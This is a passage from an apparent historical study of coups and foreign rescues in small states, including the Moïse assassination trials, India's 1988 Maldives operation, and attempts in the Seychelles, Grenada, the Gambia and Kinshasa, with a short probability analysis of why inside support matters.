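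On 8 May 2026, after a trial of almost nine weeks, a jury convicted Pretel Ortiz, Intriago, Solages and Veintemilla of conspiring to kill and kidnap Moïse, among other charges. The jury also convicted them of mounting an expedition against a friendly nation, the kind of offence to which the Gambian plotters had pleaded guilty. The four face up to life in prison. In July Keegan Harricharan, a Florida financier who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, was sentenced to 20 years, according to Diario Las Américas' *Sentencian a 20 años de cárcel a financiero de Florida*.

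Sanon was tried later because of his health. *Florida pastor convicted of US charges related to assassination of Haitian President* (Fischer, 2026) reported that a jury found him guilty on all eight charges on 18 November. Sanon admitted having been in touch with people who wanted to replace Moïse, but said that they had moved on to another candidate long before the killing and that he knew nothing about it. The judge is due to sentence Sanon on 10 February 2027, and his lawyer plans to appeal.

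Haiti has not tried anyone for the assassination. Its investigating judges kept resigning because they feared for their lives, and gangs seized the courthouse where they worked. In February 2024 the fifth judge on the case indicted 51 people, including Martine Moïse, Joseph and Charles. An appeals court annulled the indictments in October 2025 and called for a new investigation.

On 20 September 2026 Haiti handed Badio and the 17 remaining Colombians over to the United States. They appeared in court in Miami the next day, under an indictment that names 30 people, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Haitian official, 17 others appear in US court involving 2021 plot* (2026). The Colombians had spent five years in Haitian prisons without being sentenced. The Associated Press' *18 suspects accused in July 2021 killing of Haiti’s president being extradited* (2026) reports that they told Haitian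 courts their captors had beaten them, threatened them with death and made them sign documents in a language they did not understand. Colombia's president has offered them legal help, according to Suarez and Rueda's *Colombia's president offers support to veterans extradited to US* (2026).

### Failed coup or assassination

For the Florida group, the killing was a failed coup. CTU and Veintemilla's company had contracts with Coq Thélot that were worth nothing unless she took office. The group had tried twice to take Moïse alive, and Intriago's messages to the police chief make sense only if he hoped the plan could still succeed. The men seem to have believed that a judge's signature was enough to make the police cooperate.

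But they made few preparations to govern. There is no good evidence that they planned to seize the radio stations or ministries that night, or to present Coq Thélot to the country in the morning. The reason could be incompetence, which the group had already shown on 19 June. The lack of planning would also make sense if someone in Haiti wanted Moïse dead and used the Florida group's men to kill him. Such a sponsor would not have needed to install a new president, and might have preferred that the gunmen not survive to talk.

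Badio is the main reason to take this second possibility seriously. He arrived late, took over directing much of the operation in Haiti and gave the attackers their information about the house. Defence lawyers have called him the mastermind, a claim that helped their clients. Martine Moïse has also said that the gunmen searched her husband's papers until they found what they wanted, though nobody has established what it was. Rivera testified that his men had instructions to take money from the house, so the search may have been partly robbery.

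The two readings may be true of different people. There is strong evidence that the Florida group wanted to install a president, but the case for a hidden sponsor rests mostly on gaps in the story. Nobody has shown whom Badio answered to, if anyone, or who arranged for the guards not to fight. In September 2021 Haiti's chief prosecutor asked a judge to charge Henry, citing phone calls between him and Badio hours after the killing. Henry denied any involvement, and the prosecutor lost his job within days.

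Badio's trial may answer some of these questions. Coq Thélot died a fugitive in January 2025, so she can no longer say whether she knew that the arrest had become a killing.

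## Outside protectors: the Maldives in 1988 and other rescues

Hired fighters landed in Malé, the capital of the Maldives, before dawn on 3 November 1988. Bodyguards hid the president, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, while his government appealed to half a dozen countries, and Indian paratroopers reached him that night. Gayoom had most of a day to get help, while Jovenel Moïse had time for only a few telephone calls before the gunmen reached his bedroom.

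Joshi, who commanded the Indian parachute battalion that went in, describes the operation in *Operation Cactus Maldives* (2017), and Sharma, the army chief in Delhi, describes it in *Operation Cactus* (2016). They disagree on several points. Joshi is usually the better witness to events in the islands, because he was there.

### Luthufi's bargain

The Maldives is a chain of low coral islands south-west of India. The capital, Malé, fills one small island, and its airport is on another, Hulhule, a short boat ride away. In 1988 the country's only armed force was the National Security Service (NSS).

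Abdullah Luthufi, a Maldivian businessman with a farm in Sri Lanka, organised the attempt. He got his fighters from the People's Liberation Organisation of Tamil Eelam (PLOTE), an armed group that had lost ground to the rival Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka's civil war. Joshi reports that Luthufi promised PLOTE's leader, Uma Maheswaran, a base and sanctuary in the islands. Luthufi had much less trouble recruiting than Mike Hoare and Simon Mann did, because PLOTE's men already belonged to an organisation. Under the deal, PLOTE would get its reward only if Luthufi won.

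Brewster (2014), in *Operation Cactus*, puts the attacking force at 80 to 200. Sharma heard on the morning of the attack that there were 100 to 200 attackers, while Joshi's superiors told him 100 to 500. The figure of 500 probably reflects the confusion of the first hours, and that many people would have been hard to fit into the boats Joshi describes.

The fighters left Sri Lanka in three trawlers on the night of 31 October. Near Malé they seized two fishing boats, and at about 3.30 a.m. on 3 November they landed at the commercial harbour and at a ferry jetty close to the NSS headquarters. They soon held the radio and television stations. They broke through the boundary wall of the headquarters, but machine-gun fire drove them back each time they tried to enter the building.

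They also failed to find Gayoom. Brewster writes that he took refuge in the NSS headquarters, but Joshi, who met him that night, says Gayoom's bodyguards had moved him and his family to a private house some distance away.

### Operation Cactus

Pakistan told the Maldivians it could not help. Sri Lanka put 85 commandos on standby, and Malaysia reportedly alerted its navy, which was three or four days' sailing away. The United States had a Marine detachment at its Indian Ocean base on Diego Garcia, but the State Department ruled out direct intervention and worked with Britain to coordinate an Indian response.

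At 8.15 a.m. Ronen Sen, an official in Indian Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's office, telephoned Sharma at home and asked whether the army could help. Sharma said yes, although India had no force ready for such a task. The operations staff could not find a map of the Maldives, so the navy lent its charts, which showed the islands only in outline. An officer at the parachute brigade's base in Agra said he needed three days to assemble a battalion.

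Gandhi came to the operations room at 11.15 and asked how many soldiers might die. Sharma said he expected no casualties, but that there could be as many as a thousand if the men had to parachute in at night or the attackers shot down an aircraft. Gandhi approved the operation.

At Agra, Joshi had only about 65 per cent of his battalion. A planning team arrived from Delhi at 3.30 p.m. and proposed dropping paratroopers onto a piece of open ground in Malé, which Joshi thought absurdly small. He and the other officers refused and chose to land at the airport instead. India's high commissioner to the Maldives, who was home on leave, then noticed that the diagram on the briefing board showed the wrong island, Gan, a former British base some 400 kilometres south of Malé. He gave the soldiers a tourist book with photographs of the airport, the capital and President Gayoom, and they passed it round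 on the aircraft so that they would recognise the president.

Two Ilyushin transports took off at about 6 p.m. According to Sharma, they stopped at Trivandrum, in southern India, and landed at Hulhule shortly after midnight. Joshi, who was on the leading aircraft, says they flew past Trivandrum without stopping, and his timings put the landing at about 10 p.m. He is almost certainly right, since a 3,000-kilometre flight should take about four hours.

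A codeword had told the crew that the airport was still in friendly hands. The control tower turned on the runway lights for a few seconds so that the pilot could line up, and again just before he touched down. About 300 paratroopers arrived in the first airlift, by Brewster's count. They secured the airport island in about 45 minutes without a fight.

They then had to find boats. Sharma says Delhi had arranged for the boats at Malé to move quietly across to the airport. Joshi found one rescue boat with room for about 50 people, and his men spent an hour and a half collecting seven speedboats from a nearby resort. As they set out, they saw a ship leaving the harbour. It was the *Progress Light*, a merchant vessel that the attackers had hijacked and were using to escape with hostages. The paratroopers hit it with three rockets, which slowed it.

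In Malé, NSS guides took the soldiers to the deputy defence minister's hiding place, and he put them in touch with the president's hiding place. Gayoom's bodyguards hesitated to let the Indians in until the deputy minister contacted them again. The president was at the NSS headquarters by about 2 a.m. and spoke to Gandhi at 4.30. Joshi declared the capital secure at 11 a.m., after his men had searched house to house and caught about 20 attackers and sympathisers.

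### The pursuit and the dead

Indian patrol aircraft found the *Progress Light* with American help, and two frigates, the *Godavari* and the *Betwa*, closed in. The hijackers threatened to kill their captives. Helicopters dropped depth charges as a warning, the frigates opened fire, and Indian marines boarded. By then the ship was more than a thousand kilometres from Malé, according to the Maldives Independent's *Story of the 1988 coup attempt* (2012).

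Accounts of the hostages conflict. Brewster says that the attackers took 27. By another count, 20 of these were rescued, four were killed and three went missing. Joshi reports that 68 were rescued and five were shot, though his higher figure may include everyone the sailors took off the ship. Sharma writes that the hostages were safe and mentions no deaths, which is very hard to accept given the other accounts.

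The death toll usually given for the whole attempt is 19, including eight NSS members. Sources disagree about whether most of the other 11 were attackers. No Indian soldiers died.

India handed the captured men over for trial in July 1989. Under Indian pressure, Gayoom commuted their death sentences to life imprisonment. His predecessor as president, Ibrahim Nasir, denied accusations of involvement and received a pardon in 1990. Most of the Indian troops left within weeks, but about 150 stayed for a year. Sharma says Gayoom asked for them so that they could train his security forces.

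### Why India arrived in time

Gayoom kept power because he avoided capture long enough for his government to ask for help, the airport stayed open, and Indian troops arrived before the country began to obey the attackers.

If the attackers had caught President Gayoom at 4 a.m., they could have made him withdraw the request for Indian help or held him hostage. India would then have had to decide whether to invade at the request of an official whom the president had contradicted.

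The airport mattered just as much. When the vice-chief of the Indian army asked about a parachute drop, a former commander of the brigade estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the men would land in the sea. The brigade had orders to wait at Trivandrum if hostile forces held the airport and no drop was possible. Going by ship would have taken days.

Indian troops landed in the Maldives about eighteen and a half hours after the attackers. The news took almost five hours to reach Sharma, and the flight took four. Deciding, assembling the men and loading the aircraft took the other nine or ten hours. Lack of preparation therefore delayed India more than distance did.

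The attackers could not get anyone to obey them during those hours. As long as troops in the NSS headquarters were still firing and nobody had produced the president, officials had good reason to wait. News that foreign troops might be coming also helps a government before they arrive, because soldiers who expect a rescue are less confident that the coup will succeed and so less likely to join it.

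France had built its African policy around sending troops quickly. *Airpower in Peripheral Conflict* (Lorell, 1989), a RAND Corporation study, describes a system of small garrisons at overseas "reception bases", backed by units in France that could fly out to join them. The garrisons kept the airfields usable, so the larger force could stay at home until a government needed it. This system let France cut its forces in sub-Saharan Africa and Madagascar from more than 60,000 in 1960 to under 7,000 by the end of the decade.

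### The Gambia, 1981

In 1981, seven years before the Maldives rescue, Senegal saved the Gambian government in a much bloodier intervention. The rebels were civilians and disaffected members of the Field Force, the paramilitary police unit that served as the country's army. Early on 30 July their leader, Kukoi Sanyang, and ten others walked to the force's depot outside the capital, where an accomplice let them into the armoury. By dawn the rebels held the radio station, the airport and State House.

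President Dawda Jawara was in London for the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana Spencer. The plotters had waited for him to leave, which probably made the capital easier to take but left him beyond their reach. He asked Senegal for help under a 1965 defence agreement. Senegal had already sent 150 soldiers the previous October, after a soldier murdered the Field Force's deputy commander.

Losing the airport was less serious for Jawara than it would have been for Gayoom, because Senegalese troops could come overland. Senegal sent in about 400 on 31 July and had some 2,700 there by 6 August. They crushed the revolt, but 500 to 1,000 people died.

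By then the rebels were much more than a small band. Between a third and a half of the Field Force took part, and the rebels armed civilian supporters from the armoury. Senegal therefore had to fight for a city full of armed people, whereas most of the attackers in the Maldives fled when they saw the transport aircraft land.

### The Seychelles, 1986

India's operation in the Seychelles aimed to stop a coup before it began. Ogilvy Berlouis, the defence minister, was plotting against France-Albert René, the president Hoare had failed to overthrow in 1981. *Flowers are blooming*, by Brewster and Rai, revealed India's part in stopping Berlouis. The fullest details are in Seychelles Reality Today's *How India averted UK supported coup* (2013), a blog post that appears to reproduce their article.

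In June 1986 either Indian or Soviet sources told Delhi that a coup was close. An Indian frigate, the *Vindhyagiri*, was already on its way to the islands for their independence celebrations. When it arrived, the crew reported an engine-room defect as an excuse to stay, and a local firm made minor repairs to support the story. For 12 days the crew practised helicopter assaults in public view and turned the ship's main gun as a warning to the plotters. René stayed in his palace with about 50 North Korean bodyguards. The authorities arrested six men, but not Berlouis.

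Berlouis tried again in August, while René was at a summit in Harare. Rajiv Gandhi lent René his own plane to fly home early, and by one account René arrived disguised as an Indian woman in a sari. Berlouis and four army officers had to resign.

The frigate's effect is hard to judge. Berlouis had 30 mercenaries and 350 Seychellois according to some reports, but Indian sources considered these figures too high, and several plots may have been under way at once. The judgement that the ship prevented a coup comes largely from Indians who took part in the operation. The plotters did hold back while it was there, though, and a protector already in port does not have to worry about airfields or reaching the president in time.

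### Benin and Niger

The two most recent rescues were from army mutinies rather than attacks by outsiders. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they had failed to capture him. His government asked Nigeria for air support and then for ground troops, according to the Nigerian president's office. Nigerian jets helped loyal forces drive the mutineers out of the television station and an army camp, and France provided surveillance and logistical help. Talon appeared on television that evening. Cotonou is close to the Nigerian border, so help could arrive within hours.

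In Niger, Russian troops protecting the junta were already at the scene when soldiers mutinied. Around midnight on Friday 28 August 2026, young soldiers took comrades hostage at the air base beside the airport in Niamey, the capital, while others opened fire near the presidential palace 12 kilometres away. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that many of the mutineers had been fighting jihadists, whose attacks had killed large numbers of soldiers over the previous year. The airport houses the local headquarters of Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry with an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in the country.

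The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guards sent against them and held the base for hours. Analysts quoted by ABC News in *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) said either side could have won until the Russians joined in, on the ground and from the air. Russia's ambassador said Niger had asked for help. He had a reason to promote Russian protection, but the analysts gave much the same account.

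Foreign troops already in a country cannot help if their own government does not want to use them. The generals in Niger who needed Russia's help in 2026 had taken power in July 2023, when the presidential guard locked up the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. France had about 1,500 soldiers in the country, and the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene militarily, but neither used force. The guards held Bazoum from the first morning, so any rescue attempt risked getting him killed.

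### The micro-state debate of the 1980s

Governments and scholars began seriously discussing the defence of micro-states after the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island of about 100,000 people, in October 1983. The political scientist George Quester published "Trouble in the Islands: Defending the Microstates" that year, and in 1985 Sheila Harden edited *Small Is Dangerous*, the report of a British study group. Commonwealth leaders, many of them from small states, met in New Delhi a month after the invasion and commissioned the study that became the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Vulnerability* (1985).

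Enlarging the army was an obvious remedy, but a limited and risky one. A country with a few hundred thousand people can afford only a small force, and its soldiers may turn on the government. The Seychelles expanded its forces after 1977, then faced a mutiny in 1982 and plots by its own defence minister in 1986. In The Gambia, too many members of the Field Force were disloyal for it to protect the president, and it was large enough to overthrow him. A small force can still help if it resists. The NSS could not defeat Luthufi's men, but by holding its headquarters it helped give India time to arrive.

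Small states could also pool their forces. Several eastern Caribbean islands and Barbados agreed on a regional security system in 1982. Such an arrangement works best among neighbours that trust and can quickly reach one another. Faizal compared the Maldives, the Seychelles and Mauritius and found little basis for a common Indian Ocean response. The three countries' problems came mostly from being small islands rather than from anything particular to that ocean, and she concluded that they could do very little to improve their own security.

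The remaining option was to find a patron, as Gayoom and Jawara did. Britain was a natural candidate for many former colonies, but it preferred prevention. A minister told Parliament in July 1984 that Britain aimed to avert crises through bilateral links and regional cooperation (Hansard 1984).

*Vulnerability* puts much of its emphasis on domestic politics. Its chapter *External Threat and Internal Security* argues that domestic dissension makes outside interference more likely, and gives Grenada, Lesotho and the Seychelles as examples. The argument fits several of the mercenary cases. Ali Soilih fell in 1978 because hardly any Comorians would defend him, and Hoare's backers were exiles from René's coup. It explains the Maldives less well, because there is little sign that Malé's residents rose to support Luthufi. Good government may reduce the number of people who want a coup, but a foreign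 armed group that needs a base can attack without any popular grievance.

By the time the Commonwealth updated its study in the 1990s, concern had shifted to money laundering and drug trafficking. Paul Sutton, a specialist on small states, told Times Higher Education in *Small states get security conscious* that these were likelier threats than "a larger state just walking in and taking over".

### What protection costs

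A protector saves whoever is in power, democratic or not. René had seized office by force and ran a one-party state, and Niger's junta had overthrown an elected president. Brewster calls Gayoom's government only "nominally democratic", and Gayoom stayed in power until 2008. A ruler who expects foreign troops to rescue him has less need to keep his own people content. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center in New York, told ABC News that Africa Corps puts sustaining regimes ahead of fighting jihadists. Security in the region has worsened, and anger at the deaths caused by jihadists led Niger's soldiers to mutiny.

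Still, letting the attackers win would not necessarily have been better for the public. If Joshi is right about the bargain, a victory for Luthufi would have given a foreign militia a base in the Maldives. The stronger argument against protectors is that, after a rescue, they could press the government they saved to hold fair elections or share power, but they usually have other priorities.

Some protectors want something specific in return. In 1982, within months of its rescue, The Gambia joined Senegal in a confederation that lasted until 1989. India asked for less from the Maldives, but it wanted recognition as the region's leading power. India's cabinet secretary, B. G. Deshmukh, was pleased at the acceptance of "our role as a police force in the area". A Sri Lankan newspaper wrote that smaller countries feared Indian "hegemonism".

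The protector's interests were clearest in Mauritius, an Indian Ocean island whose population is mostly of Indian descent. *Operation Lal Dora*, another article by Brewster and Rai, describes how the prime minister, Anerood Jugnauth, asked India in February 1983 for help in case his finance minister, Paul Berenger, attempted a coup. According to one of Jugnauth's advisers, Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister, promised that her air force would arrive within five hours, but Mauritius was well beyond the air force's airlift range. When a crisis came in March, India planned to send two battalions by warship, which would have taken about a week, including preparation. The army and navy quarrelled over who would command them, the army's vice-chief advised against the plan, and Gandhi used her intelligence services instead.

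Another of Jugnauth's advisers said that India and the United States had been giving him false intelligence about Berenger's socialist links. If so, India was exaggerating the danger to Jugnauth even as he turned to it for protection. Berenger belonged to an elected government, and the evidence that he was planning a coup is thin. India wanted to keep Mauritius within its sphere of influence, and Jugnauth's fear of a coup gave it a reason to intervene.

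A protector may even be on the attackers' side. France let Denard sail for the Comoros in 1978 without warning the government there, and French troops removed him in 1989 and 1995. A ruler is safer with more than one protector, because each may have reason to stop the others from replacing him. René had more protectors than most. By October 1986 he had North Korean bodyguards, Indian naval support and, reportedly, some 50 Soviet troops. According to one account, the warning about Berlouis's second plot came from South Africa's security services, some of whose officers had helped Hoare try to overthrow René five years earlier.

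## How small a force can seize a state

A few dozen men took the Seychelles in one night in June 1977. Four years later, Mike Hoare landed on the same island with about fifty men and got no further than the airport. The number of attackers explains little on its own. The outcomes differed mostly because of who opposed the attackers and who helped them.

### The Seychelles in 1977

In 1977 the Seychelles had about 60,000 people and no army. Its only armed force was a new unit of 120 police, which served mainly as a guard of honour and kept all its weapons in one armoury. President James Mancham thought having no army made him safe, because soldiers had overthrown several other African leaders. One of his aides disagreed, saying that "twenty-five men with sticks" could stage a coup, according to Mwananchi's *When ousted Seychelles president used 680 Hotel*.

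The best evidence on the preparations is a letter of 9 June in the British High Commission file *Principles and procedures of granting independence* (1977). The left wing of Prime Minister France-Albert René's party had trained 30 or 40 Seychellois, possibly more, on an outer island or in Tanzania, and had won over some middle-ranking and senior police officers. On 5 June, Mancham was in London for a Commonwealth summit and all but two of his ministers were also away, while every minister from René's party was at home.

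The shooting in Seychelles started at two or three in the morning. The attackers captured the armouries within half an hour and took the radio station and the airport at the same time. Only a handful of people died. Gregory Mattson, the American chargé d'affaires, had been at a party with the plotters the evening before. In an interview in ADST's *Seychelles Country Reader*, a collection of American diplomats' recollections, he says that ministers from Mancham's party woke him at about four and asked what he was prepared to do. He avoided answering and turned on the radio, which was playing revolutionary rock music.

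Nobody knows exactly how many attackers there were. The first communiqués gave the number as 200, which the British High Commission thought too high. Country Studies' *Seychelles Coup by Rene Supporters, 1977* gives 60. Mattson remembered a few score, with at most 20 weapons between them.

René denied knowing of the plan, but he was running the coup from the central police station when Mattson telephoned him later that morning. René gave him permission to drive around the island. As Mattson drove into town, two drunken gunmen who had not heard about the permission pointed machine guns at him, and an unarmed policeman persuaded them to let him through. Ordinary police were working for the new government within hours of the coup.

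### Grenada in 1979

The Grenadian attackers were also local. They came from the New Jewel Movement, a left-wing opposition party led by Maurice Bishop. According to Martin (2019), its leaders later said they had acted in a hurry after hearing from inside the police that the prime minister, Eric Gairy, meant to have them detained and killed. Gairy was in the United States when they attacked.

At about 4.15 a.m. on 13 March 1979, some 45 members of the movement attacked the army barracks at True Blue and set them on fire. Caribbean Beat reports that the garrison numbered about 100, nearly all asleep and unarmed, and that sympathisers in the army had apparently given the attackers weapons. Most of the soldiers ran. The attackers then took the radio station, about two miles away, without firing a shot.

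At 6.15 a.m. the movement announced on the radio that the government had fallen and told the police to surrender. GrenadaRevo's *Operation Apple* describes people with cutlasses and makeshift weapons going to their local police stations and forcing the officers to give up. Captured ministers discouraged resistance. Some of Gairy's supporters gathered at police headquarters to fight, but gave up when they realised most of the island was already lost. By 5 p.m. every police station had surrendered, and two or three people had died.

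Bishop's 45 men beat the army, but they controlled Grenada only with the help of thousands of people who already knew the party and came out after hearing its announcement on the radio. Foreigners could have burned the same barracks and read out the same announcement, but few Grenadians would have had any reason to join them.

### Attackers and defenders

| Attempt | Attackers | State's total forces | Defenders where the attack took place | Result |
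|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 1977 | About 100 | About 600 soldiers in the city | Palace guard, then troops from the main camp | Failed |
| Seychelles, 1977 | 30 to 60 | 120 armed police, no army | Few able to reach their weapons | Succeeded |
| Comoros, 1978 | 22 to 50 | No reliable figure | A militia, soon overcome; the army did not resist | Succeeded |
| Grenada, 1979 | About 45 | 100 to 300 soldiers | Most of the garrison, asleep and unarmed | Succeeded |
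| Seychelles, 1981 | About 53, with the advance party | No reliable figure | Airport police, then soldiers from the camp next door | Failed |
| Maldives, 1988 | 80 to 200 | No reliable figure | Troops inside their headquarters, number unknown | Failed |
| The Gambia, 2014 | 8 | No reliable figure | Gate and tower guards, number unknown | Failed |

The successful forces were no larger than most of the failed ones. The Seychelles, the Comoros and Grenada each fell to perhaps sixty men at most, while larger forces failed in Benin and the Maldives.

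The ratio of attackers to the state's total forces does not explain the results either. Benin's army outnumbered the raiders by about six to one and won, but Grenada's lost in minutes despite outnumbering its attackers by somewhere between two and nearly seven to one.

The number of defenders who were at the site of the attack, with weapons in hand and willing to use them, separates the cases better. Grenada had hardly any such defenders, while The Gambia had enough to kill three of the eight attackers. At Cotonou, the palace guard kept about 40 attackers out for roughly two hours, until help came from the main camp.

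Reinforcements can quickly change the ratio of attackers to defenders. Witnesses told the UN Security Council commission that Hoare's men seemed to be in command at the airport until soldiers arrived from the Pointe Larue barracks. His force could beat the airport police but could not also hold off a garrison within walking distance.

This explanation is partly circular, because nobody can count the willing defenders until the fighting starts. But some of what mattered was visible beforehand, such as whether soldiers were asleep and unarmed, and so unable to fight however loyal they were.

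### The size and readiness of the army

Research on coups by a country's own soldiers suggests that a large army does not make a coup more likely. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that linked larger armies and higher military spending to fewer coup attempts. One explanation is that plotters in a large army must recruit and coordinate more people. In the paper's own data, for 1979 to 2019, countries whose armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier had fewer coup attempts. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues argue that officers fear a bloody fight between armoured units if part of the army refuses to join.

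These findings do not apply directly to outsiders, who have no comrades in the army to coordinate with. To them, an armoured vehicle is only a threat. Even so, the defenders' few armoured cars did little to stop the raiders at Cotonou or Hoare's men in the Seychelles, and the infantry nearby mattered more.

Keeping weapons locked up protects a president from his own troops but also delays those troops when someone else attacks. Mancham's 120 armed police were of little use once the plotters had the armoury. The Gambian rebels of 1981 gained a similar advantage by starting at the armoury.

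René learned from his own coup how exposed the country was, and he created an army with Tanzanian help. The Christian Science Monitor's *But this land of winter escape is vulnerable to coups* counted that army among the obstacles Hoare had faced, and an account in Seychelles Nation describes Tanzanian soldiers fighting alongside the Seychellois at the airport. According to the British letter of 1977, taking the Seychelles "from within or without would not be difficult" with competent planning, but by 1981 taking the country from outside had become difficult.

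The new army alone may not explain why Hoare failed in 1981. Of these cases, his attempt and the 1977 coup come closest to an experiment, since they took place on the same island with forces of similar size, but too much else changed for a good comparison. The 1977 group had the prime minister and part of the police on its side, and the president was abroad. Hoare had promises from exiles, and René was in the country.

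### Capitals where everything is close together

Small capitals help attackers because the places they need to control are close together, so a band may reach the president before he knows what is happening. Mahé, the main island of the Seychelles, is about 17 miles long and four wide, and State House stood just up the hill from the centre of town. Cotonou was similarly compact.

The short distances also help defenders. Troops from the main camp at Cotonou reached the palace in time to save it, and in the Seychelles the soldiers were next to the airport. The first hour matters more in a compact capital, and the side that is ready has the advantage.

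A few dozen men also have trouble controlling even a small capital, because they have to split up between several places. Hoare's plan had about six main targets, and Roger England told the UN commission that a team of three would have run a command post at the telecommunications centre. That left perhaps eight men for each place, so the plan made sense only if nobody resisted.

Plotters who seize the capital may control little else. The British High Commission noted that the new Seychelles government's authority was at first thinly spread over the three main islands. The government survived because nobody on the other islands organised a fight. In 1975 the Comorian plotters needed Denard because they held Moroni but the president still held Anjouan.

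### Islands

Isolation can prevent an island government from getting help, or even calling for it. The Seychelles plotters cut the international telegraph link in 1977, though its manager persuaded one of their commanders to leave the local telephones working. Mattson could still reach the outside world through an American satellite tracking station, and his British colleague had to ask him to copy his first report to London, where Mancham was staying. Mancham had no foreign troops to bring back, and eight days later the United States recognised René's government.

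Isolation is also dangerous for attackers, who may have no way to leave. Hoare's men had to hijack an airliner to escape, and the Indian navy caught the men fleeing the Maldives on a stolen ship. Defeated mercenaries in the Congo, by contrast, had been able to cross into Angola or Rwanda.

A government awaiting rescue depends heavily on its airport staying open. The airport in the Maldives stayed open, but the one in the Seychelles was closed for nine days after Hoare's attack, stranding about 1,000 tourists. A government that needed rescue by air could not have waited that long.

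Being a small island does not seem to invite coups either. Robinson, writing about the events of 1977, calls coups in small island states rare, with only one in the English-speaking Caribbean and only one Pacific state affected. The table includes only islands that were attacked, and most small islands have never had a coup.

### Luttwak's preconditions

The best-known general account of when coups are possible is *Coup d'État* (2016), the strategist Edward Luttwak's revision of a handbook he first published in 1968. His three preconditions, quoted in Hot Air's *Is Russia ripe for a coup?* (2022), are that only a small part of the population takes part in politics, that the state is substantially independent of foreign powers, and that it has a political centre.

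Many of the states in this history met Luttwak's first condition, that few people take part in politics. As The Worthy House explains his argument, power in a country with broad participation is too widely spread to seize quickly, and officials are less willing to obey people who break the rules. Soilih's Comoros had little organised political life that could have resisted Denard. Grenada's coup, however, succeeded partly because so many people took part, so popular participation obstructs plotters only if people oppose them.

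Weak states often fail the second condition, even when they look easy to attack. People in another country may decide whether a coup lasts. Foreign influence saved the government in the Maldives and helped the attackers in the Comoros in 1978.

A foreign power with influence in a weak state may still not intervene against a coup. When France-Albert René took power in the Seychelles in a 1977 coup, the United States had about 120 people at its tracking station there, but only five were Air Force officers and none could have fought a coup. Washington disliked René's politics, but he let the station continue, so the United States kept what it most wanted from the islands.

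Attackers can seize a political centre, but this helps them only if the rest of the state follows orders from it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) quotes Luttwak's definition of a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take control of the rest. A colonel may already command such a segment. Outsiders fall furthest short of Luttwak's model because they lack one. Hoare had none, and Denard had to find his among Comorians who had worked for the former president.

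Luttwak also says that plotters must carry out many separate operations almost simultaneously, which takes a large trained team. A micro-state has fewer places to seize, so the team can be smaller, but it must still be large enough to do several things at once. Luttwak assumes that most of the team already belongs to the state.

His approach resembles military planning, whereas Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do. War on the Rocks summarises one of Singh's objections, that the two sides in a coup belong to the same country and are often reluctant to use heavy force against each other. This reluctance is another advantage that outsiders lack, because a sentry who hesitates to shoot his own captain has much less reason to spare a foreigner.

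### Kinshasa, May 2024

About 50 attackers entered the centre of Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, before dawn on 19 May 2024. Their leader, Christian Malanga, was a Congolese exile who had sold cars in Utah, returned to serve as an army officer and left again in 2012. In 2017 he had declared himself president of a government in exile called New Zaire.

Around 20 of the men attacked the home of Vital Kamerhe, the economy minister and a candidate for president of the National Assembly. His guards kept them out, and two police officers died. Malanga and others got into the grounds of the Palais de la Nation, which houses the president's offices. They displayed the flag of Zaire, the country's name under Mobutu, and Malanga broadcast live on Facebook. "Felix, you're out. We are coming for you," he told President Félix Tshisekedi.

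Malanga reached the seat of government but did not capture the president. No army unit joined him, and no minister or well-known politician told officials to obey him. The security forces regained control within about three hours. They killed Malanga and three of his followers and captured most of the rest.

Malanga's force was about the size of the one that took Grenada. But Bishop's men had defeated the country's army before they went on the radio, and many listeners already supported their party. Malanga's broadcast showed a few men with flags outside an office building in a city of many millions, so soldiers elsewhere had no reason to think he was winning.

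In September 2024, a Congolese military court sentenced 37 of 51 defendants to death, including three Americans, and acquitted the other 14. The Americans were Christian Malanga's son Marcel, Marcel's friend Tyler Thompson, and Christian's business associate Benjamin Zalman-Polun. Marcel and Zalman-Polun said that Christian had threatened to kill them if they did not take part. Human Rights Watch objected to the case against Jean-Jacques Wondo, a Belgian-Congolese researcher also sentenced to death, because it seemed to rest on a 2016 photograph of him with Malanga. Congo let Wondo return to Belgium for medical reasons in February 2025.

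Tshisekedi commuted the three Americans' sentences to life imprisonment on 1 April 2025 and sent them to the United States a week later. Federal prosecutors then charged them with conspiring to provide weapons, explosives and other support to a rebel army. They also charged a fourth man, Joseph Moesser, whom they accused of giving explosives training at his home in Utah. All four pleaded not guilty.

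The figure of 50 probably overstates Malanga's fighting strength, because it relies heavily on the number of people arrested. Some recruits may also not have known what they were joining. A former school football teammate of Marcel's said Marcel had offered him up to $100,000 for four months of security work, and other acquaintances heard about a family holiday or a project to build wells.

### Why the odds do not simply multiply

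Acceptance abroad is one of the seven steps used to compare these cases. If a band has a 70 per cent chance of completing each of the other six, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all six is about 12 per cent (0.7⁶). At 90 per cent for each step, the chance rises to about 53 per cent, so small improvements at every step make a large difference overall.

The steps of a real coup are not independent, mainly because support from inside the government helps with several of them. In the Seychelles in 1977, the attackers did not have to risk suspicion by crossing a border as a tour group. Friendly police officers made it easier to seize the armouries and to get the rest of the police to obey. René was already prime minister, so officials had a familiar leader to follow.

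Suppose half of all plots have real inside support and a 90 per cent chance of success at each of six steps, while the other half have no inside support and a 50 per cent chance at each step. The first group succeeds about 53 per cent of the time and the second less than 2 per cent, so about 27 per cent of all plots succeed. That is more than twice the 12 per cent that would succeed if every plot had the average chance of 70 per cent at each step. Roughly 97 per cent of the successes come from the group with inside support.

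Inside support brings a risk, because any official who knows about a plot can report it. If recruiting officials cut a supported group's chance of keeping the secret from 90 to 60 per cent, its overall chance of success would fall to about 35 per cent, which is still far better than the chance without support. These numbers are invented, but they help to explain why Hoare and Lamin Sanneh so badly misjudged their chances, since each thought he had inside support when he did not.

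### What the record leaves out

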